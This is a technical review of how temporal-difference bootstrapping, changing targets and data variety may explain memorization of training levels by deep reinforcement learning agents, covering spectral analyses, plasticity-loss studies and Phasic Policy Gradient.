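Suppose state A gives a reward of 1 at each visit and state B gives none. Their true values are 50.28 and 49.72, almost equal because the agent will spend half its time in each state whichever one it starts from. If all predictions start at zero, TD learning predicts 0.73 and 0.26 after one unit of time, so A looks nearly three times as valuable as B. Monte Carlo learning predicts 31.8 and 31.4 after the same time, already in the right proportion. The early TD predictions are close to a scaled copy of the rewards because little information has passed back from later states.

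Bootstrapping barely speeds up the learning of differences. The rate for any pattern lies between $1-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, so TD learning is at most about twice as fast as Monte Carlo learning on the roughest patterns, but 100 times slower on the smoothest at $\gamma = 0.99$. In the example, the absolute gap between the predictions is 0.47, smaller than the true gap of 0.56. A network fitting these early predictions is therefore under no more pressure to separate A from B than it would be with the true values, but it has almost nothing else to learn.

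Theorem 4.1 describes the same imbalance in terms of the training loss. If the eigenvectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the squared TD error is

$$\|R + \gamma P V_t - V_t\|^2 = \sum_i (1-\gamma\lambda_i)^2 c_i(t)^2.$$

In the two-state example, an error in the difference between A and B counts about 32,000 times as much as an equal error in their common level. A critic can therefore have a very low TD error while all its values are far too low. When the eigenvectors are not orthogonal, the products between different patterns can push the squared error above the sum. The sum is therefore not an upper bound in general, although the paper gives it as one.

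Lyle and colleagues also ran TD learning on Mountain Car, a control problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They divided the positions and velocities into a grid and compared the 25 smoothest eigenvectors with 25 non-smooth ones, which have negative eigenvalues. Relative to its initial size, the error fell faster along the non-smooth eigenvectors. The true value function was mostly smooth but had a sharp edge, so the table had some non-smooth parts to learn early. If the true value were the same everywhere, learning non-smooth patterns quickly would only remove roughness from the initial predictions.

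### Longer returns and one-way levels

The agents in the Procgen studies use TD(0.95), which lies between the two extremes. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, extends the equations to longer returns. For TD($\lambda$) they give a rate of

$$\frac{1-\gamma\lambda_i}{1-\lambda\gamma\lambda_i}.$$

The table applies this to the two-state example.

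| Method | Smooth rate | Non-smooth rate | Smooth error left at $t=1$ | Non-smooth error left at $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step TD | 0.01 | 1.79 | 99% | 17% |
| TD(0.95) | 0.17 | 1.02 | 85% | 36% |
| Monte Carlo | 1 | 1 | 37% | 37% |

The ratio between the two rates falls from 179 in one-step TD to 6 in TD(0.95). At Procgen's usual discount factor of 0.999, it falls from about 1,800 to 52. PPO should therefore show the effect, but much more weakly than an algorithm that uses one-step TD.

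The assumption that $P$ has a full set of eigenvectors fails for a level in which each state leads to the next with certainty and the agent never goes back. All the states before the end then share the eigenvalue 0, and there are too few eigenvectors to describe every possible error. For such matrices, the thesis replaces single eigenvectors with larger blocks, but here the blocks give no order of learning because they all have the same eigenvalue.

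The equation for $dV_t/dt$ still has a solution in this case. Suppose the only reward comes at the end and all predictions start at zero. At a state $k$ steps before the final one, the fraction of the error that remains after time $t$ is

$$e^{-t}\sum_{j=0}^{k}\frac{t^j}{j!}.$$

At $t = 10$, about 7% of the error remains in the state 5 steps before the final one, 58% at 10 steps before, and 95% at 15. Monte Carlo learning would have left less than 0.01% in every state. The values spread backward through the level at about one state per unit of time, so for much of training they drop steeply between states near the goal and earlier ones, while the true values hardly change from step to step. The claim that early TD predictions are too rough therefore holds here too, even though the eigenvector argument doesn't apply.

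The analysis also assumes a fixed policy. In the two-state example, the smooth error takes about 69 units of time to halve, while the non-smooth error takes 0.4. An agent that keeps improving its policy may change the true values well before the network has learned their smooth part, which would prolong the imbalance.

The more serious omission is noise. The equations average over chance, so Monte Carlo learning appears to fit $V^\pi$ directly. A real agent fits individual returns, which can differ sharply between neighboring states because of noise. These targets are also rough, and the theory does not predict that fitting rough targets has any advantage over bootstrapping.

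### Generalization and stability with fixed features

Lyle and colleagues use a kernel $K(s, s')$ to describe interference in a network. The kernel measures how much a unit error at $s'$ changes the prediction at $s$. For gradient descent it is $\nabla V(s)\cdot\nabla V(s')$, known as the neural tangent kernel. This kernel changes as a real network learns, but stays fixed in the limit of infinite width.

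Theorem 4.2 covers a critic that trains on some states, $X$, and not on others, $Y$. Writing $\delta_X$ for the TD errors at the training states, the predictions change as

$$\frac{dV_t(X)}{dt} = K(X,X)\,\delta_X, \qquad \frac{dV_t(Y)}{dt} = K(Y,X)\,\delta_X.$$

In ordinary supervised learning, a network's predictions for inputs outside the training set do not affect training. With bootstrapping, they do if a training state leads to such an input, because the prediction there is part of the target. Updates to the critic then change its own target, and this change is never checked against experience.

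For example, suppose a critic trains only on state A. The step from A to B gives a reward of 1, and no reward follows, so the true values are 1 at A and 0 at B. Both predictions start at zero, $\gamma = 0.99$, and $K(A,A) = 1$. When the prediction at A moves by one, the prediction at B moves by $k = K(B,A)$. The TD error at A changes at a rate of $-(1-\gamma k)$ times its current value.

If $k = 0$, the critic learns the correct value of A but nothing about B. If $k = 0.9$, raising the prediction at A also raises the prediction at B, which raises the target for A. The prediction at A settles at 9.2, more than nine times its true value. If $k$ is above about 1.01, the predictions grow without limit. Monte Carlo learning gives A a value of 1 for every $k$, because its target never includes the prediction at B.

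Lyle and colleagues found the same conflict on a circle of 50 states with a reward at state 25. The agent always moved to the next state, and the critic trained only on states 1 to 40. They used a kernel whose interference falls off with distance, and they varied its reach. With a very short reach, the critic fitted the training states well but predicted zero for the other ten. With a long reach, Monte Carlo learning predicted those ten better but could not reproduce the sudden change in value at the reward. TD learning with the same long reach diverged at $\gamma = 0.99$.

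A condition for stability that Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, take from earlier work by Achiam and colleagues shows how little interference is certain to be safe. If the critic trains equally often on all states and the learning rate is small enough, learning converges as long as

$$(1+\gamma)\sum_{j \ne i}|K_{ij}| \le (1-\gamma)K_{ii}$$

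for every state $i$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the total interference from all other states has to be below about 0.5% of an update's effect on its own state. Learning can also converge when the condition fails, so this is far from a requirement, but it explains why an algorithm that resembles a lookup table is easier to keep stable.

This problem matters more for agents that learn from stored experience than for PPO. With the standard Procgen settings, each copy of the game contributes 256 consecutive steps to a batch, and only the state after the last step is used as a target without also being trained on. PPO therefore has little need to suppress interference to avoid the runaway predictions in the circle example.

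Lyle and colleagues draw a second conclusion by combining the kernel equations with the order of learning in a table. A smooth kernel extends smooth patterns well to new states, but those patterns reach the training targets last. They illustrated this with random walks on random graphs, using a kernel built from the 20 smoothest eigenvectors. When the targets were the true values, training on more states improved the predictions elsewhere. When the targets contained only the 20 least smooth patterns, more states did not help. Targets made from returns over only a few steps had the same problem. The result for the least smooth patterns is nearly true by construction, since the kernel cannot represent them, but it shows why a smooth network gains little from targets that lack smooth patterns.

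With a fixed kernel, however, the harm is temporary. If $V_0$ is the initial prediction and $K(X,X)$ is invertible, the predictions at untrained states are always

$$V_t(Y) = V_0(Y) + K(Y,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\left[V_t(X) - V_0(X)\right].$$

With a fixed kernel, a critic's predictions at untrained states depend only on its current predictions at the training states, not on the order in which it learned them. If no untrained state serves as a target, a TD critic and a Monte Carlo critic that both reach the true values on the training states make identical predictions everywhere else. Bootstrapping can have a lasting effect only if it changes the kernel, which means changing the network's features.

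### Finite steps and changing features

To study changing features, Lyle and colleagues consider the size of the gradient steps. A smooth training path bends continually, while an actual update moves the weights a finite distance in a straight line. The discrepancy acts like an extra force on the weights. If $f(\theta)$ is the TD update direction and $L$ is half the squared TD error with the target held fixed, then a path that follows the real updates more closely is

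$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = f - \frac{\alpha}{2}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\|\nabla L\|^2 + \gamma\,(\nabla V^\top P\,\nabla V)f\right].$$

This is Observation 4.2, with the published plus sign in front of the bracket changed to a minus to match the proof. The first term in the bracket penalizes large gradients of the loss, so it favors weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. The other term arises because each update also moves the bootstrapped targets. It depends on how closely the gradient at each state aligns with the gradient at the states that follow.

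Lyle and colleagues argue that the gradient penalty discourages interference. Early TD errors vary sharply between neighboring states, so if a network generalized smoothly, its updates would conflict. Keeping the states separate lets the network fit these errors without large conflicting gradients.

The equation alone does not establish this. Suppose two states have gradients of length 1 with dot product $c$, which measures their interference. If their errors are $+1$ and $-1$, then $\|\nabla L\|^2 = 2 - 2c$, and the penalty is smallest at $c = 1$, where interference is greatest. If both errors are $+1$, the squared gradient is $2 + 2c$, and the penalty favors less interference. So when neighboring errors have opposite signs, the penalty by itself favors more interference, contrary to the argument.

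In an appendix, Lyle and colleagues acknowledge a similar tension between their correction, which favors aligned gradients, and table-like updates. They answer that the network also has to fit the rough targets. At $c = 1$, the two updates cancel exactly, so the network can't learn the difference at all. Unrelated gradients, with $c = 0$, let it learn the difference at a lower penalty than opposed gradients would. This is plausible, but it depends on how the two pressures balance, which the equation does not determine. In the thesis, Lyle adds that the effect on interference is hard to work out in closed form because it depends on the network's second derivatives.

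The approximation also holds only for short stretches of training. Its error grows with the cube of the product of the step size and the number of steps. With a step size of 0.0001, that product reaches 1 after 10,000 steps, at which point the error is no longer small. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but the agents in question use optimizers that rescale each weight's step and carry over momentum from previous steps.

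The case for lasting harm therefore rests on experiments. In one demonstration, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on rapidly oscillating sine functions and then on a value function. They measured the error on the training states and on a finer grid of states in between. Networks that had started with high-frequency targets predicted the in-between states poorly, even though they had the same final targets as the other networks.

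This shows that rough early targets can change how a network generalizes later, which couldn't happen if the network's kernel were fixed. It doesn't show that TD learning produces targets rough enough to do this, because the experimenters chose the sine functions and the first stage involved no bootstrapping. Lyle and colleagues also measured interference in trained agents, using a statistic they call update rank, to see whether real TD learning has this effect.

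### Smooth over time and smooth over images

In the table argument, a function is smooth if it changes little from one moment of play to the next. Neural networks tend to learn functions that are smooth over images, so that similar images get similar outputs. The argument holds only if these two kinds of smoothness match. Otherwise, a network could learn a difference between successive states without having to separate similar images.

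Lyle and colleagues expect the two kinds of smoothness to coincide in most settings of interest, since consecutive frames of a game usually look alike. Their counterexample is an agent walking through a door between two areas. The frames just before and after can look completely different, although they are one step apart and have nearly the same value. A network can easily give these frames different values and has to learn to give them similar ones.

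States can also look alike without being connected by transitions. The opening screens of the two Ninja levels look much alike, but no action leads from one level to the other during an episode. A function that is constant within each level but differs between them is therefore perfectly smooth over transitions, however similar the levels look. The theory thus gives a reason to expect a network to memorize individual states, but we need a further argument to expect it to recognize whole levels.

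### The objection that networks underfit rough value functions

Neural networks usually learn in the opposite order from a TD table. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes this tendency, called spectral bias, as learning a function's low-frequency parts much faster than its high-frequency parts. If networks have trouble fitting rough functions, it seems odd to blame their poor generalization on fitting such functions too early.

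Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a test in which the state is a position between 0 and 1 and the reward equals the position. Each of two actions moves the agent according to a random piecewise-linear rule with ten turning points. The optimal value function is jagged even though the rules are simple, because applying such a rule repeatedly folds the line up. In a variant with a smooth sine reward, the value function had more high-frequency variation at longer horizons and higher discount factors.

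A four-layer network trained with bootstrapping for 400 passes over 2,000 transitions produced a curve much smoother than the true value function. The same network underfitted in the same way when trained directly on the true values, and so did a 12-layer network. After 2,000 passes, the four-layer network fitted the true values well. The underfitting came from slow learning of the function's rough parts, which occurred with or without bootstrapping.

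The kernel equations are compatible with both findings. In the two-state example, suppose an update at A changes the prediction at B by a fraction $k$ of the change at A, and vice versa. The kernel then multiplies the smooth rate by $1 + k$ and the non-smooth rate by $1 - k$.

| Interference $k$ | Monte Carlo: smooth rate | Monte Carlo: non-smooth rate | One-step TD: smooth rate | One-step TD: non-smooth rate |
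|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 | 1.792 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.179 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 0.999 | 1.999 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

In every row, bootstrapping increases how fast the network learns the non-smooth pattern relative to the smooth one by the same factor of 179. Which pattern it learns first depends on the network. At $k = 0.9$ the non-smooth pattern still comes first, at 0.99 the two rates are about equal, and at 0.999 the smooth pattern comes first even with bootstrapping. The underfitting objection therefore rules out the general claim that deep TD agents learn non-smooth patterns first, but not the comparative claim that a given network learns them earlier, relative to smooth ones, than it would from Monte Carlo targets.

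Yang and colleagues' remedy is also consistent with the conflict between stability and generalization. They passed the input through a layer of sine functions, called Fourier features, which let a network learn high frequencies faster and made its updates more local. The modified network fit the test problem perfectly in 400 passes. On eight simulated robot-control tasks, they removed the target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic that normally supplies stable bootstrapped targets. Without it, the ordinary agents failed on every task, while those with Fourier features lost little performance on seven of the eight. Yang and colleagues regard the reduced interference as an advantage, which it is for learning a single task, but they did not test the agents on new levels.

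*Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues, 2024) tested a related design, networks with periodic activation functions, outside its training conditions. These networks ended up with high-frequency features whatever frequencies they started with. They learned from less experience than otherwise identical networks with standard activations, but performed worse when noise was added to the observations. Penalizing large weights removed part of this disadvantage. The results support the idea that being able to fit rough value functions makes a network generalize less well, although noisy observations are a much milder test than an unfamiliar level.

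The benefit of high frequencies also depends on the task. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) compared value networks built on polynomials of different degrees, with higher degrees allowing faster oscillation. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, degree 4 worked well but degree 8 made performance collapse. On Acrobot, a swinging task with a more complicated value function, degree 8 led to a better final policy. The paper attributes the collapse to the more flexible network fitting noise in the TD targets, which then fed into later targets. This is another way bootstrapping can favor roughness, and it is separate from the order of learning because it depends on noise that the table analysis averages out.

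### Evidence from successor representations

A successor representation records how often an agent can expect to visit each state in the future, with later visits discounted. In matrix form it is $(I - \gamma P)^{-1}$, and multiplying it by the rewards gives the value function. In *Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction*, Azad, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) trained networks to approximate the successor representation by bootstrapping, mostly in simulated mazes. The networks compress each state and action into a list of $d$ numbers, so a larger $d$ allows finer distinctions.

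Making finer distinctions by increasing $d$ from 25 to 400 did not improve performance in a maze of four rooms, and larger values of $d$ raised the error between predictions and bootstrapped targets. Azad and colleagues conclude that the larger networks make mistakes when fitting high-frequency parts of the dynamics, which are hard to predict, and that bootstrapping then amplifies these mistakes.

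Making the agent repeat each action several times improved performance. Repeating an action $k$ times raises the eigenvalues of that action's transition matrix to the power $k$, so with ten repetitions an eigenvalue of 0.8 shrinks to 0.11 while an eigenvalue of 1 stays the same. This removes detail from the dynamics and leaves the broad structure. Five to ten repetitions worked best in the four-room maze, and too many removed information the agent needed.

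Azad and colleagues describe their finding as related to that of Lyle and colleagues, and it suggests that bootstrapping works poorly with high-frequency detail. But Azad and colleagues' networks do badly because they predict the fine detail wrongly, whereas the networks in Lyle and colleagues' theory learn it too soon. The tests also used new starting points and goals without systematically holding back mazes, so they provide little evidence about memorized levels.

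### When early targets are useful

A theoretical result from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) weakens the assumption that early bootstrapped targets teach bad features. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* analyzes small two-layer networks on a specially constructed family of tasks with $H$ stages and observations of $d$ numbers. In these tasks, the expected TD target is a constant plus a quadratic function of the current observation, however inaccurate the prediction for the next stage is. An early target can therefore have the wrong size but still have the right general shape.

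Li and colleagues prove that a single TD update moves the network's hidden features toward this quadratic pattern, provided the target contains enough of the pattern. Updating the whole network also gives better predictions than updating only its output layer. A partly trained critic at one stage can then help the critic at the previous stage learn useful features, even if that earlier stage gives no reward. Training does not have to finish at one stage before it starts at another, and the number of updates required grows roughly in proportion to $H \times d$.

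These tasks avoid the difficulties that concern Lyle and colleagues. Each stage has its own network, so an update at one stage cannot interfere with the predictions at another, and the expected targets are smooth functions of the observation from the beginning. The result still rules out the idea that bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic is harmful in itself. Early targets can teach a network good features if they already have the general form of the final targets. This is least likely when the early targets mostly reflect immediate rewards that change abruptly from one state to the next.

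## The view that changing targets do lasting harm to a network

Lyle and colleagues showed with sine functions that early targets can harm a network's later predictions even without bootstrapping. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues had already argued more broadly, in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), that a network can generalize permanently worse if it first trains on data or targets that are later replaced. If they are right, value prediction and bootstrapping matter mainly because they add to these changes.

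Even when the game stays the same, the states a reinforcement-learning agent visits change during training. At first it mostly visits states near the start of a level, and it reaches later ones only as its policy improves. The true values also change with the policy, and bootstrapped targets change even when the policy does not. Igl and colleagues call these changes transient because they fade as the policy settles.

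### Image classifiers that start on altered data

Interfering with an agent's training also changes what it explores, so Igl and colleagues first tested the idea on image classifiers. They trained each network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, for 2,500 passes over the data. They altered the training data during the first 1,000 passes and used the full, correct training set for the remaining 1,500. The test images stayed the same throughout.

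The experimenters altered the training data in three ways. In the first, every label was wrong at the start, and they corrected a fixed number after each pass. In the second, they did the same but also redrew the remaining wrong labels at random on every pass. In the third, all labels were correct, but the network started with a small fraction of the images and received more after each pass. The network made the same number of updates per pass in this version as in the others.

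| Early training data | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full and correct | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Wrong labels, redrawn on each pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels, fixed until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Few images, correct labels | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All the networks eventually fit the training set almost perfectly, but those that started on altered data made between 14% and 58% more errors on the test images. The extra 1,500 passes over correct data did not remove the difference.

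The greatest harm occurred when the labels never changed, so "changing targets" describes the cause too narrowly. The result also suggests that rough targets don't fully explain the harm. Random labels are about as rough as targets can be, since they differ arbitrarily between similar images, yet they did less harm than correct labels on a few images. Memorization fits the order of harm better. A network can't memorize labels that change on every pass, but it can memorize fixed wrong labels, and a small set of correctly labeled images is even easier to memorize.

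Igl and colleagues attribute the lasting harm to networks keeping old features that are good enough. To test this, they trained networks for 700 passes on data with a fixed share of unaltered examples, then for 800 passes on the correct data. After each stage, they measured how useful the features were by freezing the encoder and training a new output layer on the correct data. First-stage features that supported a test accuracy of only about 30% hardly affected the final result, while those that supported about 60% lowered it markedly. Networks apparently replace nearly useless features but keep moderately useful ones. General damage, such as neurons that have stopped responding, is unlikely to be the main cause, since networks that started on the most heavily altered data recovered well.

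Level cues could survive in the same way. If an encoder learns early in training that a blue background means a long Ninja level, that feature stays useful on the training levels, so later updates are unlikely to remove it. This is a conjecture, because Igl and colleagues did not look for level cues in their agents.

### Relearning the policy in a fresh network

The remedy is to train a fresh network on the harmed network's outputs, which can work if those outputs are still good on the training data. Igl and colleagues trained new classifiers for 1,000 passes on the labels that the harmed networks assigned to the training images. The new classifiers matched the test accuracy of a network trained on correct data from the start. This was almost certain to work, because at least 99.8% of those labels were correct.

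The idea is more useful in reinforcement learning, where there is no set of correct labels to go back to. Simply starting again would discard the policy that the agent needs to reach informative states. Igl and colleagues' method, Iterated Relearning (ITER), keeps the policy and replaces the network:

1. Train a policy and value function with an ordinary algorithm, in their case PPO.
2. Create a student network with fresh random weights.
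3. Train the student to reproduce the outputs of the current network, the teacher, on states that the teacher visits.
4. Discard the teacher and continue reinforcement learning with the student.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The student minimizes

$$L = \alpha_\pi L_\pi + \alpha_V L_V + L_{PG} + \lambda_{TD} L_{TD}.$$

Here $L_\pi$ measures how much the student's action probabilities differ from the teacher's, and $L_V$ is the squared difference between their value predictions. In the general method, the weights $\alpha_\pi$ and $\alpha_V$ shrink to zero during each distillation phase. The other two terms are the usual policy and value losses, adjusted because the teacher chose the actions. They reduce the drop in score when the student takes over, and the agents performed worse without them.

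In the main experiments, the teacher kept learning while the student trained on the same batches, so the student's targets still changed, but much less than they would have over a whole training run. To keep the targets completely fixed, the experimenters would have had to freeze the teacher and collect extra data with it.

Igl and colleagues tested ITER on six Procgen games with 500 training levels each. The schedule allowed two replacements per run. ITER raised the average score on new levels above that of PPO, and it also improved an agent with a stronger form of regularization. In Climber, a platform game, scores rose on new levels but not on training levels, as expected if the student had learned features that generalize better. In BigFish, scores rose on both new and training levels.

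These results provide little evidence about the games in which memorization seems worst. Igl and colleagues left out Maze, Heist and other games because PPO's performance on new levels barely improved after a short initial jump. ITER also helped in Multiroom, where the agent has to find its way through connected rooms with a new random layout every episode. The agent could not have memorized those layouts, so ITER must have corrected something other than memory of particular levels.

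It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the steadier targets. Igl and colleagues acknowledge that training a student network to copy a teacher of the same design can improve test accuracy even when the data never changes. But the gain can't come from dropping value prediction, because the student copies the teacher's values and also learns from bootstrapped targets.

### Failing to fit and failing to generalize

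Many researchers now study such effects as plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to learn new targets. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) distinguish two problems that the term covers. In the first, a network can no longer reduce its training loss. In the second, which they call primacy bias, it fits new data but generalizes poorly because of what it learned earlier. Igl and colleagues' classifiers had primacy bias, since their training errors were close to zero.

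The 2025 paper also casts doubt on whether the harm is permanent. In its experiments, classifiers trained on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 passes, then on all of it for another 70. With ordinary training, the networks that started on less data generalized worse. Keeping the weights from growing and raising the learning rate again for the second stage removed the gap. Larger updates relative to the size of the weights apparently let the networks replace their old features. Igl and colleagues had used a constant learning rate, as is common in reinforcement learning, so their "permanent" effect may depend on that choice.

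Raising the learning rate repeatedly had mixed effects on Atari agents. It helped most when the agents made many updates per step of play and returned to a low rate later in training. In other settings, the agents often scored about the same as they did with a single gradual decrease. These agents played the same games throughout, so the experiments do not show whether the method reduces a generalization gap between levels.

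Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured performance on unseen levels. They trained PPO agents in ten rounds on CoinRun and on a small grid game in which the agents collect jewels. Between rounds, they replaced the 100 training levels, added 100 more, or rearranged the pixels. They compared agents that kept their weights with agents that started each round from random weights.

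When the levels in the grid game were replaced, agents that kept their weights did worse than agents that started afresh, even on the current training levels, although old and new levels came from the same distribution. When levels were added, keeping the weights helped somewhat in training, but the agents generalized worse than those that started afresh. Layer normalization, a standard technique that rescales the activity within each layer, restored training performance but did not reliably restore performance on new levels, so an agent can regain the ability to fit new data and still generalize poorly. After pixel rearrangement, layer normalization even made test scores worse than doing nothing.

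The harm can be more severe in agents that learn from stored experience. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, then updated its networks 100,000 times on that data. After almost a million further steps of normal training, the agent had still not recovered.

They also gave an agent with new weights the stored experience of one that had failed because it made nine updates per step. The new agent learned quickly, so the data had been good enough and the problem was in the old networks. Periodically resetting an agent's networks while keeping its experience raised the average score on a set of control tasks from 501 to 656. These tests had no held-out levels and do not show whether the old networks failed to fit the later data or fitted it badly.

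The harm also depends on how quickly the targets change. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, repeatedly gave a network new random labels for the same images of handwritten digits. After 50 abrupt changes, its training accuracy had fallen from 100% to chance. When the labels moved toward each new set in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed almost perfect. PPO limits how far the policy moves on each batch, so its agents may be less prone to this failure than the abrupt tests suggest.

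Gradual change also preserved test scores in Liu and Mou's experiments, but Igl and colleagues' classifiers generalized worse even though their data changed gradually over 1,000 passes. A likely reason is that Liu and Mou's early tasks were as informative as the later ones, while Igl and colleagues' networks started on much poorer data. An agent that starts with a random policy is closer to Igl and colleagues' case.

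### Predictions that separate the explanations

The table shows where each explanation leads one to expect harm.

| Experiment | Value targets | Bootstrapping | Changing targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn only a policy, with no critic | No | No | Yes |
| Learn Monte Carlo values while the policy improves | Yes | No | Yes |
| Train a fresh critic on fixed final values | Yes | No | No |

A policy-only learner would adjust its action probabilities from the returns it collects, without predicting value, but its data would still change as it improved. The image classifiers show that this kind of harm does not require a value function, though they are not agents. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) provides the nearest evidence from reinforcement learning. It reports that stronger changes in the training data drove PPO's actor to collapse on Atari and simulated robots, regardless of how well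 the critic performed. However, the collapse was in training performance, and PPO's actor still learns from advantages that the critic helps to compute.

A policy-only learner could have a generalization gap without any lasting harm from changing targets, because recognizing a level can help an actor earn reward even when nothing about training changes. A better test would be to train a fresh network to imitate the finished policy on the same levels. If the new network had a smaller gap, the original network's training history would be a likely cause, although a separate control would be needed to measure any benefit from imitation itself.

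Training a fresh critic on fixed final values can distinguish the changing-target explanation from the value-target explanation, but not from the bootstrapping explanation. To fit the final values in Ninja, even a fresh critic would have to tell the levels apart. Lyle and colleagues ran a partial version of this test on Atari by training networks on a finished agent's action values. When noise was added to the image, these networks chose actions more consistently than the agent did. However, noise in a familiar game is a much weaker test than a new level, and the result does not show whether the trained networks had fewer level cues.

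### Bootstrapping as a source of changing targets

A defender of the bootstrapping explanation can reply that bootstrapping causes much of the change in targets. Suppose a policy always finishes a Ninja level and has 50 steps to go, but the critic still predicts zero everywhere. The Monte Carlo target is about 9.5 from the start. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the bootstrapped target starts at about 0.8 and rises toward 9.5 as the critic's predictions for later states improve, a roughly twelvefold increase even though neither the policy nor the true value has changed.

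Research on plasticity supports this reply. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested value-learning agents in settings where the bootstrapped target was the main thing that changed. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites several studies that link such targets to plasticity loss. One of these studies found inactive neurons even in agents that learned from a fixed dataset. Changing inputs could not have caused this, so the survey suggests that changing targets contribute more.

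However, most of this evidence concerns whether networks can keep learning. Bootstrapping also does not account for all the harm from early experience. Nikishin and colleagues varied how many steps of actual reward their agents' targets included. Resets did not improve their Atari agent with 3-step targets, but raised its score by up to 40% with 20-step targets. The longer targets depend less on the network's own predictions and contain more noise from individual episodes. If bootstrapping were the main cause of the harm, resets should have helped less with the longer targets.

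## The view that the fault lies in too little varied data

The explanations so far all trace memorization to value learning, whether to what the targets contain, how the agent builds them, or how they change. On a fourth view, a network memorizes when it trains hard on a small, repetitive sample, whether it predicts values, actions or the next image. If so, an encoder can train heavily on value and still generalize, provided each update draws on enough varied experience.

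The best evidence for this view is an algorithm that deliberately puts value information into the policy's features and still beats PPO on new levels. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a way to learn from less experience.

### How Phasic Policy Gradient works

Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) uses separate policy and value networks. The policy network also has an auxiliary value head, which has no role in choosing actions or computing advantages and exists only to train the encoder beneath it. Training alternates between a policy phase and an auxiliary phase:

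1. In the policy phase, the agent collects a batch of experience. It makes one pass of PPO updates to the policy network and one pass of value updates to the value network, then stores the observations and their value targets. It does this 32 times.
2. The algorithm records the action probabilities that the current policy gives for every stored observation.
3. In the auxiliary phase, it makes six passes over everything in the store. The policy network learns to predict the stored value targets through its auxiliary head, and the value network trains further on the same targets.
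4. The algorithm empties the store and starts a new policy phase.

During the auxiliary phase, the policy network minimizes

$$L^{joint} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(V_{\theta_\pi}(s_t) - V_t^{targ}\right)^2\right] + \beta_{clone}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{old}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\right)\right].$$

The first term is the auxiliary head's value error. The second measures how far the action probabilities have moved from the recorded ones. With $\beta_{clone} = 1$, the encoder can reorganize its features to predict value as long as the agent still acts nearly the same on the stored observations. The penalty does not discourage the features from encoding level cues.

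Cobbe and colleagues give two reasons why PPG works better than PPO. First, value gradients in an ordinary shared encoder disturb the policy at every update, whereas PPG confines them to occasional phases in which the penalty protects the policy. A single-network version that blocked value gradients from the encoder during the policy phase performed almost as well as the two-network version. Second, value learning tolerates more passes over the same data. One pass was close to the best setting for the policy, while additional auxiliary passes generally helped up to about six.

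The auxiliary phase also makes the value network more accurate, which could help the policy without changing the policy's features. To check this, Cobbe and colleagues moved the value network's extra training into the policy phase and left only the joint loss in the auxiliary phase. The agents did only slightly worse. Sharing features therefore seems to matter more in Procgen than having an accurate value network.

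These experiments measured how fast agents learned, and the evidence on generalization came later. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reported that, across all 16 Procgen games in the standard easy-mode setup, PPG's scores averaged 137% of PPO's on the training levels and 160% on new ones. Variants of PPG also took the top two places for generalization in a 2020 Procgen competition, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021).

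### What a larger store of experience changes

A PPO update uses one batch of 16,384 steps, while the auxiliary phase uses 32 such batches, or 524,288 steps. In a game with 50-step episodes and 200 levels, the auxiliary store contains about 52 episodes per level, compared with about 1.6 in a PPO batch.

A larger store of data should make simple cues less useful. If only one level in the batch has a blue background, a network can predict its value from the color alone. A larger store is likely to contain several blue levels of different lengths, so color is no longer enough. The network then has to rely on either a finer cue or something that predicts value in many levels.

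Cobbe and colleagues did not single out this advantage. They varied the number of batches between auxiliary phases from 2 to 32, found that frequent auxiliary phases hurt performance, and conjectured that each phase interferes with policy learning. But an agent with an auxiliary phase after every two batches also stores only two batches. The number of auxiliary updates in each phase is proportional to the size of the store, so the total over a run stays about the same. The experiment therefore changed both the frequency of the auxiliary phases and the variety of their data.

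*PPG Reloaded* (2023) found in experiments on all 16 games that agents performed equally well with frequent auxiliary phases and few passes over the data, as long as the data stayed diverse and the penalty on changing the policy stayed strong. This contradicts the idea that infrequent phases or heavy reuse of value data explain PPG's success. It also means varied data is only part of the explanation, since the penalty matters too.

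In 2025, Garcin and colleagues repeated the experiment on auxiliary batch size and also measured what the actor's features contained. PPG's features retained about 76% of the information about the level that was available in the observations, compared with 65% for a shared PPO agent. Garcin and colleagues attribute this increase mainly to additional gradient updates, since PPG makes four times as many value updates as shared PPO. But scores and value information rose only when those updates used large, varied batches.

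This result is hard to reconcile with a ban on value training. If all value information harmed the actor, the batches that added the most of it should have produced the worst agents. Garcin and colleagues conclude that the actor learns level-invariant value information from varied batches, meaning the part that remains informative once the level is known.

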